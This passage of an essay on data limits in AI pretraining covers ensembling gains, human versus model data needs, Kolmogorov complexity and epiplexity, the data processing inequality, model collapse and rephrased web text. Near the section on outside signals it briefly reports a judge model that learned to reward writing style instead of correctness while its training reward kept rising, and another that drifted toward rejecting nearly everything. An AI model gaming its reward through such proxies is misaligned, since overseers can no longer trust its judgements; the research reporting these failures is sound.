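Nearly all of these gains come from datasets thousands of times smaller than those of leading models. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves suggest that the saving stays constant as datasets grow. But *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) concludes from models of 14 to 600 million parameters that computation becomes a poorer substitute for data as both the model and the dataset grow. Chai and Xiong, who measured the value of repeated tokens directly instead of inferring it from a fitted law, found that repeats hold their value better when there is more data per parameter. No public experiment is large enough to settle how scale affects the saving.

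Even if the gains carry over in full, they require a very large amount of computation. If the ratio of parameters to tokens and the number of passes stay the same, computation grows with the square of the dataset's size. Kim and colleagues' best single model had seven parameters per token and was trained for eight passes. Using the same proportions on Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would take about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, nearly 900 times the estimate for Grok 4, and would roughly double the effective data. At fivefold growth a year, training runs would reach that size around 2029. The full version of Mandal and colleagues' method, with 18 parameters per token and 960 passes, would take about 270,000 times Grok 4's computation, or close to eight years of growth. Less extreme settings would give part of the benefit with much less computation, and developers will presumably use those. So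 computation can probably multiply the effective data by a factor of a few this decade, on top of ordinary repetition, but a factor of ten looks out of reach for the largest models until the 2030s.

### How much data does a person need?

The main reason to think that much larger savings are possible is that people learn from far less data. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens by adulthood. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the gap close to a millionfold. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which makes the gap 180,000-fold. A millionfold gap would require 200 trillion, more than any developer has disclosed for a language model. Patel adds that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times as much data,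 even counting the teenager's 16 years of everyday physical experience.

The comparison is rough, because a model trained on trillions of tokens knows far more facts and languages than any one person. Still, it seems right that people learn more than models do from the same amount of data. Kim and colleagues happened to use 200 million tokens, the same as Patel's figure for a childhood, and their best ensemble was clearly less capable than an eighteen-year-old.

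One objection is that people don't start from nothing, because evolution has already done the equivalent of pretraining. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 percent codes for proteins, while a leading model's parameters occupy terabytes. (At two bits for each of three billion base pairs, the genome is under one gigabyte, which strengthens his point.) Evolution can't have passed on the contents of a trained network. He thinks it more likely supplied good settings and goals for learning, and that the learning itself happens within a lifetime. He also points out that an educated adult can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers, whereas models need many expert examples for each new skill even after pretraining.

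The genome argument is evidence against the idea that people inherit knowledge. It is weaker evidence that their learning efficiency evolved easily, since a short set of instructions can take a very long search to find. The important question for developers is whether researchers can find an equally good learning method without repeating that search. The small size of the genome is mildly encouraging, because the human learning method has to fit in it.

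Another objection is that words are a small part of what a child takes in. Patel puts the total at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens when sight, sound and touch are included. He replies that people who are blind or deaf from birth are just as intelligent, and that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. He gives no figure to support the last claim, and a child raised among fluent signers may see a great deal of language. People who lack one sense also still have the others, so the example shows that no single sense is essential, but not that sensory experience contributes little. Even if the objection is entirely right, it can't close the gap, because a hundred billion tokens is still 360 times less than 36 trillion.

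By the refitted scaling law, the brain's size explains only a small part of why people need less data than language models. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, while a leading model has perhaps 5 trillion parameters, by Patel's guess. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is 20 times larger. Making a compute-optimal model 20 times larger would cut the data it needs by a factor of about four, and making it infinitely large would cut it by a factor of seven. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. The law covers only one family of training methods, though, and better regularisation and ensembling have already improved data efficiency by a factor of several at small scale. Matching a person would require a further improvement by a factor of hundreds, which probably takes a new way of learning.

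Patel thinks developers can profit even if their models learn less efficiently than people. It wouldn't be worth training a person who had to read every public repository before they could program, but a developer pays to train a model on that code once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. This works for common tasks, where developers can collect or produce enough examples. It helps much less with work that is new each time, because the examples don't exist in advance.

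## Can a learner become more complex than its dataset or environment?

Every saving in data described so far eventually runs out. The third step of the argument implies that this must happen, because a learner cannot take in more than its dataset or environment holds. An exact version of that claim is a theorem in algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. However, the theorem restricts learners much less than the third step suggests.

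### The bound

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and stops, no matter how long the program runs. A billion characters of "010101…" have a very low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A billion coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a billion bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of flips. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant, since a program can begin with an interpreter for another language.

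Applying a procedure f to x adds at most the complexity of f itself, plus a constant c:

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$$

Training is a procedure of this kind. It starts from a dataset D, a training algorithm A (including the design of the network and the number of steps) and a random seed s, a number from which the computer generates the starting parameters and the order of the data. It ends with the weights W, another name for the trained parameters. So

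$$K(W) \le K(D) + K(A) + K(s) + c$$

To prove this, take the shortest programs for D, A and s and add a few fixed lines that run the algorithm on the data with that seed. The combined program outputs W, so the shortest program for W can't be longer. If the learner trains in a simulated environment E, the same proof gives

$$K(W) \le K(E) + K(A) + K(s) + c$$

Any randomness in the environment comes from the seed. If the learner also receives something from outside the simulation, such as a person's answers or a live web page, the program has to include a record of it, and the record's complexity is added to the right-hand side.

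The bound on a learner's complexity is too loose to matter for pretraining language models. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.974 nats is 2.85 bits per token, so its 1.4 trillion training tokens would take up about 500 gigabytes after the model compressed them. Its 70 billion parameters take up only 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so a 500-gigabyte limit doesn't restrict their values. The text's true complexity may be much lower, but nobody knows a program that short for producing it. The bound becomes tight only when the environment is small.

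### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the rules fit in a few hundred bytes and the learning algorithm is also short, while the trained network has tens of millions of parameters and plays better than any person. They ask where the information in the network came from.

By Kolmogorov's measure, the network contains hardly any information. Suppose the rules, the algorithm and the seed together take 10 kilobytes, and the network has 30 million parameters of two bytes each. The weights fill 60 megabytes, but their Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 10 kilobytes, because a 10-kilobyte program reproduces them exactly. That program takes thousands of hours to run on specialised chips, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't include running time.

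So the bound holds for AlphaZero, but it doesn't limit how well AlphaZero can play, because a perfect player is even simpler than AlphaZero's network. The minimax procedure tries every legal move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, then works backward to find the move that guarantees the best result. A short program can do this, so a perfect player has a complexity of perhaps a kilobyte or two. But the program would take far too much computation to run. With about 30 legal moves in each position, looking ten moves ahead for both sides means following some 3.5 × 10<sup>29</sup> lines of play. Even at one operation per line, that is 700 times the computation used to train Grok 4, and most games last much longer than ten moves.

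This settles part of the disagreement over what an environment "holds". The third step is correct if an environment holds everything that follows from its rules, but then a few hundred bytes of rules can hold more chess than any learner will ever extract. If an environment holds only what is easy to see in its rules, AlphaZero is a counterexample to that step.

Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor guide to which data is worth training on. A terabyte of coin flips has close to the highest possible complexity, but a model learns nothing from it. It is also impossible to verify that a particular dataset is highly complex. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that every formal system has some limit L such that it can't be used to prove that any specific string x has complexity K(x) greater than L, even though nearly all long strings do. Finzi and colleagues note that L is often no more than a few thousand,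 whereas leading models store terabytes.

### A measure for learners with limited time

Finzi and colleagues, whose paper appeared in January 2026, propose to measure information relative to an observer who has only so much time. They look for a program P that describes data X in two parts. The first part is P itself, with a length of |P| bits. The second is whatever P fails to predict, which takes log 1/P(X) bits to write down if P gives the data probability P(X). Only programs that finish within a time limit T count. The best one is

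$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \Big\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big] \Big\}$$

and its two parts define the two measures:

$$S_T(X) = |P^{*}|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \tfrac{1}{P^{*}(X)}\big]$$

S<sub>T</sub> is the epiplexity, the amount of structure the observer can extract. H<sub>T</sub> is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to the observer.

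Suppose there are three candidate programs for describing a file of a million bits. The first is 100 bits long and treats the file as coin flips, for a total of 1,000,100 bits. The second is 2,000 bits long and captures a pattern that leaves 300,000 bits unexplained, for a total of 302,000. The third is 500 bits long and reproduces the file exactly, but it takes a year to run. For an observer with an hour, the second program gives the smallest total, so the file has an epiplexity of 2,000 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 300,000. An observer with a year can use the third, and the epiplexity falls to 500 bits. The observer with less time therefore needs a longer program. AlphaZero's network compares with minimax in roughly this way, since the network takes far more bits to describe but far less time to run than a full search.

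With a time limit, computation can create information. Finzi and colleagues prove this for pseudorandom generators, the programs that cryptographers use to stretch a short random key into a long sequence that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. If a generator stretches a random key of k bits into an output Y of n bits, then for every observer whose running time grows as a polynomial,

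$$H_{\text{Poly}}(Y) > H_{\text{Poly}}(\text{key}) + (n-k) - c - n\,\varepsilon(k)$$

where ε(k) is the tiny advantage that the best efficient test has over guessing. Stretch a 256-bit key to a billion bits, and the result has a Kolmogorov complexity of a few thousand bits but looks to any realistic observer like a billion bits of noise.

The proof shows that a program able to compress the output would break the generator. An n-bit string is called easy if a fast program P can encode it in n − t bits or fewer. The probabilities P assigns to strings add up to one, so at most 2<sup>n−t</sup> of the 2<sup>n</sup> strings are easy, and a truly random string is easy with probability at most 2<sup>−t</sup>. If the generator's outputs were easy noticeably more often than that, P could be used to distinguish them from coin flips, which a secure generator rules out by definition. So on average P can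 hardly compress them. Like most of cryptography, the result assumes that secure generators exist.

The theorem shows that the classical inequality fails when computation time is limited, but the generator creates noise, and the epiplexity of its output stays close to constant. An explanation of AlphaZero would have to show that computation can create structure, and Finzi and colleagues rely mainly on experiments to show this.

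### Estimating epiplexity from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues restrict the search to neural networks and estimate how much information a network absorbs in training. Let P<sub>i</sub> be the network just before it sees the training example Z<sub>i</sub>, and P<sub>M</sub> the final network. The simpler of their two estimates is

$$|P| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\Big(\log\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\Big)$$

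This is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 10 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, the area is half of 7 × 1,000,000, or 3.5 million bits. The area is small for noise, because the loss never falls, and for repetitive data, because the loss falls at once. It is large when a model keeps learning from the data for a long time.

Combining this estimate with the Chinchilla scaling law gives the most structure that an arbitrarily large model could extract from a text of D tokens. With the same B and β as before,

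$$S_\infty = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\, B\, D^{1-\beta}$$

For a trillion tokens, epiplexity comes to about 11 gigabytes with DeepMind's original constants and 9 with Epoch AI's refit, or about 3 percent of all the information in the text. The rest is unpredictable detail. More computation can't raise the figure for a fixed text, and ten times as much text raises it only four or five times. Data therefore still limits pretraining, but epiplexity replaces a limit that is far too loose with one that models might reach, at least for a single pass with the standard recipe.

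The loss-curve estimate is partly heuristic, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge. It subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result need not be an upper bound. It also suggests that a program of the estimated length exists, but doesn't show that the program would run within the time limit. Their other estimate, requential coding, avoids both problems by giving a procedure for rebuilding the network. A student network generates candidate training data, a better-trained teacher selects from it, and the code records only the selections. Anyone with the student's starting point and the list of selections can repeat the training exactly. When the student and teacher make similar predictions, each selection takes few bits to record. Requential coding is two to ten times slower than the loss-curve estimate, which usually gives a figure several times larger but ranks datasets in a similar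 order.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) developed this method further in *Requential Coding*. The code for a language model trained at the compute-optimal ratio takes close to one bit per parameter. If that held for Chinchilla, its training would have put about 9 gigabytes of information into the weights, less than 2 percent of the 500 gigabytes in its compressed dataset. They also found that, among models with the same loss, the larger ones compress to smaller codes. A large network therefore isn't necessarily complex, and the size of AlphaZero's network alone doesn't show how much it learned.

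### Three rules for a row of cells

The clearest evidence that computation can create structure comes from elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells that hold 0 or 1 and update together. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns a next value of 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255.

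Finzi and colleagues compared three rules on rows of 64 cells. They ran the automaton from random rows for 1,000 steps, so that the early, untypical behaviour would die out, and used the resulting rows as inputs. They then ran it for another 48 steps and trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the final row directly from the input. The networks had one to nine layers, and the estimates are for a dataset of 100 million output tokens.

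| Rule | A cell's next value | Loss in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Falls quickly to its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Doesn't fall | Close to the maximum | Almost none |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Keeps falling slowly as computation grows | Medium | High |

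Rule 15 is easy because the 48 inversions cancel out, so the final row is the input shifted 48 places. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the networks learned nothing useful. Under rule 54, small patterns travel along the row and change in regular ways when they collide. A network can learn to recognise more and more of these patterns and predict where they end up.

Rules 30 and 54 are the same formula with the roles of the cell and its left neighbour swapped. Their programs have the same length and take the same time to run, and given the inputs, the outputs of all three rules have a Kolmogorov complexity of a few hundred bits at most. Yet Rule 30 produces noise, while Rule 54 produces structure that a network can keep learning for a long time. The length of an environment's description is therefore a very poor guide to how much there is to learn in it. A tiny change to a program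 can also destroy everything learnable in its output, which is a risk for anyone who generates environments automatically.

Finzi and colleagues suggest, based on their theory, that a procedure for making synthetic data should have no simple, fast inverse, because data from an easily reversed procedure adds little. But this property isn't enough, since Rule 30 is believed to be very hard to reverse and the networks learned nothing from it.

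### When predicting is harder than generating

Finzi and colleagues argue that a model trained to imitate a process may need abilities the process never used, and so may be able to do more than reproduce it. They borrow an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the name the detective announces at the end of a murder mystery, a reader has to work out from the clues who did it. The author didn't have to solve the mystery, because they could choose the murderer first and then plant the clues.

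They built two miniature versions of this. In the first, a program fills a table with random probabilities that each of eight symbols will follow another. It writes a sequence of 512 symbols by drawing from the table, then deletes the entries for some of the symbols. A network sees what remains of the table and predicts the sequence. It can read off the probabilities for symbols still in the table, but for the deleted ones it has to count what has followed them so far in the sequence. The trained network did both, since its final loss matched the theoretical optimum for combining the two methods. Epiplexity was higher when only part of the table was missing than when it was complete or entirely gone. The program never counts anything, so the network learned a method that the program didn't contain.

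The other version uses rule 30, run for four steps on 32 cells, with up to five cells of the input hidden. With h cells hidden there are 2<sup>h</sup> possible inputs, and the network has to rule out candidates as it receives more of the output. The loss eventually settled at h bits, the lowest possible value, and epiplexity rose with each additional hidden cell. The computation needed grew exponentially with h, which suggests that the networks were in effect trying every candidate.

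Something similar happens when a short rule has consequences that the observer lacks the time to work out. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 54 again, this time for 64 steps, and compared two networks that predicted the result. One had to give the final row directly. The other wrote out 16 intermediate rows, four steps apart, so it could in principle apply the rule repeatedly, much as a reasoning model writes out its working. With little computation, the direct network did better, and its epiplexity rose as computation increased, presumably because it was learning more patterns and collisions. Past a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step network suddenly overtook it and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the step-by-step network had found the short rule and now had enough computation to run it.

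A learner can end up with a longer description of an environment than the environment's own program, because that program is too slow to use. More computation usually reveals more structure, but in this case it eventually made most of that structure unnecessary. Finzi and colleagues expect this reversal to be rare with natural data. Simulating physics atom by atom might replace much of what a model learns from text, but no one will ever have enough computation to do it.

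### Where the reply is weaker

The experiments show structure growing out of short rules, but the proven results are weaker. Finzi and colleagues prove, again assuming secure cryptography, that there are objects whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size. For an object of a trillion bits, the logarithm is about 40 bits, or five letters of plain text. By comparison, the loss-curve estimate for a trillion tokens of text is in gigabytes. The proof is non-constructive, so it doesn't identify any such object.

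More importantly for AlphaZero, the structure in that proof is a secret key already stored in the program that generates the data, so the theorem doesn't show that a learner can extract more structure than the generator contains. Finzi and colleagues say only that a stronger claim "seems likely", namely that no fixed limit relates epiplexity to the size of the generating program. They also don't measure the epiplexity of AlphaZero's training on chess, which remains unknown, but explain it by a plausible analogy with the automata.

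Structure learned in one place may also not be useful elsewhere. Epiplexity measures structure of every kind, and a network that has learned thousands of collisions under rule 54 may be no better at merging meetings. Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee transfer to any particular task. They trained one model on each of two formats of the same online chess records, one with the moves before the final board and the other with the board first. Predicting the moves from the final board is harder, and that format had higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples of each new task, the model trained on the harder format was clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but the two models did equally well on chess puzzles.

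In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) tried to test the link between epiplexity and transfer, which they call "largely untested". They trained separate models with 124 million parameters on five kinds of text, including scientific papers, program code and Wikipedia, and gave each model seven tests it hadn't trained for. Higher epiplexity went with higher scores. The correlation was 0.88, but with only five data points that is right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05).

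They then built a system that favours the kind of text expected to add the most epiplexity at each stage of training. Average accuracy over ten tests rose as follows.

| Text selection | 124 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 42.2% |
| ADO, the best earlier method | 39.4% | 42.8% |
| By epiplexity | 39.5% | 43.3% |

The gain over ADO is within the noise for the small model and half a point for the larger one. ADO favours text on which the loss is falling fastest, so it already selects for something close to epiplexity. The results fit the theory, but the effect is small. Qiu and Andrew Gordon Wilson, who helped develop epiplexity, also worked on this test.

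Measurement remains difficult in practice. *Compositional Objectives* (September 2026) notes that neither estimate gives developers a signal for each batch of data that takes little compute and that they could use directly to adjust a network. Su and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using the current loss in place of the final loss, which is unknown during training. Their method can choose between kinds of text, but it is greedy, picking whatever looks best at the moment.

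### Consequences and facts

The bound does matter for facts that don't follow from anything the learner has. Imagine that someone rolls dice to choose a four-digit code, writes it in a letter and seals the envelope. A learner who hasn't seen inside has one chance in 10,000 of naming the code, however long it computes and however many practice letters it writes for itself. In general, if L is the content of the letter and D is everything the learner has observed, any prediction P that it makes from D satisfies

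$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{1}{P(L)}\Big] \ge H(L \mid D)$$

The right-hand side is Shannon's conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about L that remains for someone who knows D. It assumes unlimited computation, so a faster learner can't beat it. The data processing inequality sets the same limit for data made from other data. Most letters are partly predictable because they are in a known language and the sender has habits. A good model can use all of that, but it has to open the envelope to learn the rest.

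Checkmate in a given position is a different kind of unknown because it follows from the rules and the position, so a learner with enough computation can find it without any new observation. The meetings exercise from the beginning contains both kinds. A model could discover by trying that sorting by start time makes merging easy, since this follows from the task itself. But whoever set the exercise chose whether a meeting that ends at 10 should merge with one that starts at 10, and a model can only learn that choice from the instructions, the tests or other people's conventions.

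A learner may be unable to compute something even when its data determines the answer. If it has the ciphertext of an encrypted letter, a short key determines the contents, and a program that tried every key would eventually find them. For a modern cipher, no computer will finish that search. Similarly, the rules of chess determine perfect play, but no computer will finish the search needed to find it. The line between what a learner can compute and what it must observe is exact in principle, but in practice a learner may have to observe many things it could in theory have computed.

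*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the theory to markets and argues that a deterministic simulator of financial crises can teach a risk model something, because the model has to discover the regularities in the simulator's output. If the model also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of that output can fall sharply. The model presumably needs enough time to run the code, since rule 54 can be described in only eight bits and the networks still had a great deal to learn. In either case, the risk model learns consequences of the simulator's assumptions. If the simulated investors sell too slowly in a panic, a million more runs will teach the model that error more precisely, and only data from real markets can correct it.

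A short description of the environment therefore puts no practical limit on skill in mathematics, board games and much of programming. Learning the effects of an untested drug or a shop's current stock is different, because each observation adds new information to the right-hand side of the bound. An environment that a model writes without any outside source can contain only consequences of the information the model already has. The simulated office building could give the model endless practice at booking rooms cheaply, but it could not supply the prices that a real building charges.

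## Can a model's own output serve as new training data?

A language model can write text much faster and more cheaply than people, so a developer who runs short of human text might train the next model on the current one's output. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, limits what this can achieve. Many developers still train on model-written text and report large gains.

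### A limit on learning from oneself

The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. In the meetings exercise, X could be the author's choice of whether back-to-back meetings merge, and Y could be the instructions. Someone who finds both options equally likely has one bit of uncertainty about the choice. Instructions that state the choice remove that uncertainty, so the mutual information is one bit. It is zero if the instructions give no hint of the choice.

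Now let X be whatever the model is supposed to learn about, D its training data and Z the trained model. Training uses only D and random numbers that have nothing to do with X, so someone who already has D learns nothing more about X from Z. The data and the model together therefore reveal exactly as much as the data alone. That total is also what the model reveals plus whatever the data can still add to it:

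$$I(X;D) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D \mid Z)$$

The last term is the information about X that the model failed to retain. It can't be negative, which gives the data processing inequality for training:

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D)$$

Suppose a model Z<sub>t</sub> writes a dataset, and the next model, Z<sub>t+1</sub>, trains on that dataset alone. The same argument gives

$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t)$$

At best, the new model has as much information about X as the old one. It usually has less, because the dataset is a finite sample and training is imperfect. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) calls this kind of training loop information-closed.

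### What an outside signal can add

A loop becomes information-open when something outside the model helps decide what it trains on, such as a set of tests, a person's ratings or a fixed scoring guide. If S is that signal, training now draws on D and S together, and the bound becomes

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D) + I(X;S \mid D)$$

The last term is the information about X that S adds to D. For a repeated loop, Li and colleagues replace D with the current model, Z<sub>t</sub>, so each round can add at most I(X;S|Z<sub>t</sub>).

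The hidden tests in the meetings exercise are a signal of this kind. If the instructions don't mention back-to-back meetings, the model can try both versions and learn from the verdicts which one the author chose. That adds one bit of information, and further verdicts on the same point add nothing.

A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, and it reaches that maximum only when the model passes half the time. At a 2 percent success rate, it carries about 0.14 bits. A worked solution contains far more information, but much of it concerns incidental details like variable names. Li and colleagues argue that a verdict is the more efficient signal because it treats all correct answers alike. Their calculation somewhat understates what a worked solution provides, since it counts only whether the model's answer matches the reference and leaves out the reference's text.

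Li and colleagues also describe a closed loop from their ongoing work, in which they trained a model to judge whether replies met a user's requirements, such as being concise or following a requested format. In one version, the judge had to infer the requirements from the conversation, and each round of training used its own earlier verdicts. The judge accepted fewer replies every round until it rejected nearly everything, even though the replies stayed the same. Its criticisms looked plausible at each step. They give no figures for this case, and the inequality explains only part of it. The inequality implies that the verdicts will not become more informative, but not whether the judge will become stricter or more lenient.

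Random errors in the signal seem to do much less harm than this kind of drift. In another experiment, the team had a judge score 1,000 replies 16 times each against fixed requirements. The judge gave the same verdict on every requirement all 16 times for only 24 percent of the replies. A model trained with that judge still improved, including on unfamiliar kinds of task. The team's explanation is that random errors cancel out over many examples, while a consistent bias accumulates.

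Consistent bias can also come from the data used to train a judge model. When researchers trained one to assess mathematics, code and logic, all the correct examples happened to come from Google's Gemini models and all the incorrect ones from Xiaomi's MiMo, which writes more tersely. The judge learned to recognise length and style instead of correctness. Its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test did not improve. The problem disappeared once the researchers rebalanced the sources.

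### Information is not computation

The data processing inequality, like the envelope bound, does not account for limits on computation, so processing the data can help a real model a great deal without adding any information.

For example, engineers routinely remove noise from photographs before classifying them, even though this can't add information about what the photographs show. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) proves that, in a simplified classification problem, some preprocessing of this kind improves a classifier trained on any finite number of examples.

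This is a problem for Li and colleagues' criterion, which counts proof checkers as outside signals. Suppose the training data already includes the checker's source code. Its verdict on any proof then follows from the data, so I(X;S|D) is zero and the loop counts as closed. Training against the checker would still help, because a model can't work out every verdict without running it. Hidden tests can supply facts that the model couldn't derive from its data, while a proof checker mostly supplies computation. Epiplexity, which measures what a learner with limited time can extract, is better suited to proof checkers. The distinction also matters for models that set and solve their own tasks, since much of what they could gain is computation.

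A model that trains on its own samples tends to lose facts about the world, and computation can't bring them back.

### How a rare word disappears

Suppose that people complete the sentence "The meeting starts at" with "nine" 70 percent of the time, "ten" 28 percent and "noon" 2 percent. A very simple model learns these shares by counting 100 human examples, then writes 100 examples of its own by drawing at random. A second model counts those and writes 100 more, and so on. One possible run goes like this:

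| Examples written by | nine | ten | noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70 | 28 | 2 |
| First model | 66 | 33 | 1 |
| Second model | 71 | 29 | 0 |
| Third model | 74 | 26 | 0 |

The first model had a 13 percent chance of never writing "noon", since 0.98<sup>100</sup> = 0.13. In this run it wrote the word once, so the second model gave it a probability of 1 percent and had a 37 percent chance of omitting it. After that the word can't come back, because the third model never saw it. The third model's loss on a human sentence with "noon" would be infinite. (A neural network never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so its loss would be merely very high.)

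Over many runs, "noon" is gone by the fifth model's text about 53 percent of the time and by the tenth's about 70 percent. None of the models is biased against the word, and its average share over all runs stays at 2 percent because it becomes more common by luck in a few of them. The losses accumulate because a word can recover from a low count but not from zero.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the time until a word disappears grows roughly in proportion to how often it appeared in the original text. In the simple model above, a word that appears 1,000 times in a very large text has an even chance of lasting nearly 3,000 generations. Losses over a few generations therefore fall mainly on rare facts, unusual phrasings and small languages.

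### Model collapse and how to avoid it

When this loss worsens over successive generations, researchers call it model collapse. The best-known study is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, Nature, 2024). A 2023 preprint of this work reported experiments on simple statistical models, image generators and language models. Each generation trained on the same number of examples, all produced by the previous model, as in the run with "noon". Rare material disappeared first, and over time the output became repetitive.

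Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't throw away their old data. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a set of children's stories with 470 million tokens, and had each model write an equally large set. The next model trained either on the new stories alone or on the original stories plus every set written so far. They measured the loss on original stories that the models hadn't seen.

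| Model | First model | Fourth model, data replaced | Fourth model, data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

With replacement, the GPT-2 model's loss reached 2.91 by the tenth generation. It reached 9.85 when the models sampled at a low temperature, which favours the most likely tokens and so drops rare ones faster.

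For linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, the difference has an exact form. If σ² is the noise variance, d the number of inputs and T the number of examples added per generation, the error of the nth model is

$$\text{replaced: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n \qquad\quad \text{added: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

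When each generation's output is added to the existing data, generation i contributes only 1/i of the total, so its new noise has 1/i² of the usual effect on the squared error. After 100 generations, the error is 1.6 times the first model's if data is added, and 100 times if it is replaced. If the data is replaced each time with a larger synthetic set, the error grows with the logarithm of the number of generations, reaching about 5.2 times the first model's after 100. More synthetic text therefore slows collapse, but keeping the original data prevents it.

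The falling losses in the table might suggest that the synthetic stories taught the models something, but the fourth model also trained for four times as many steps. Another of the team's runs helps to separate the two effects. On a fifth of the stories, the GPT-2 model had a loss of 2.56 after one pass. Adding three synthetic sets of the same size brought it down to 2.28, whereas three passes over the original fifth brought it down to 1.99. Rereading the real stories was worth more than reading the imitations, even with fewer steps. (The "real" stories were themselves written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment had no human text in it at all.)

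This is what we would expect from the inequality. Keeping D means that nothing in it is permanently lost, but the ceiling stays at I(X;D). *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding by Kazdan and colleagues that models trained on accumulated synthetic data end up worse than models trained on the real data alone. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own test with pictures of faces, adding data slowed the damage but didn't stop it, and the generated faces lost details like glasses.

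Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly treats this part of the dispute as settled. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse mainly to progressive loss of information about the real distribution and lists two remedies: keeping old data and regularly adding new real data. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls a continuing supply of human data the standard mitigation. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) addresses how a model can keep improving. According to the paper, a model that trains on its own output improves for a while, then levels off, then gets worse. The paper's method tracks how much the model still learns in each round and switches to outside samples once that amount has stayed below a threshold for two rounds.

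By contrast, *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* finds that successive learners can settle on a stable, well-structured dataset when each trains on the previous one's output. The analysis covers only linear networks, which are much simpler than language models.

A stronger claim is that even a little synthetic data does lasting harm. Dohmatob and colleagues proved a result of this kind for simplified models. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises it as showing that a 0.1 percent share of synthetic data can stop further progress. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) gives the figure as 1 percent and notes that the supporting experiment used a language model with 124 million parameters. Its own, much larger experiments contradict the claim for at least one kind of synthetic text.

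### Rephrasing web pages

One kind of model-written training data is rephrased text. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, 2024) introduced the method. A developer asks an existing model to rewrite web pages in a given style, such as that of Wikipedia or a set of questions and answers, then trains a new model on a mixture of the original and rewritten pages. On C4, a noisy collection of web text, this made pretraining about three times faster. The facts come from the original page, so the rewriting model has less to invent.

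Kang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web text with two kinds of rephrased text and with "textbooks" that a model wrote from scratch on topics found on the web. At the larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone with a fifth to a tenth of the tokens. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text. Textbooks alone were clearly worse than web text, and a mixture with two thirds textbooks was also worse.

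The best share of encyclopedia-style rephrasing was about 30 percent at every scale tested. For questions and answers, it fell from around 50 percent in small runs to 30 percent in larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5 percent in small runs and rose with scale. The finer search included 20 percent and 50 percent but nothing in between, so the 30 percent figure is presumably interpolated.

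Using a larger model to do the rewriting helped only up to a point. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model produced better text than a 3-billion one, but the 70-billion model's text was no better than the 8-billion model's and sometimes worse.

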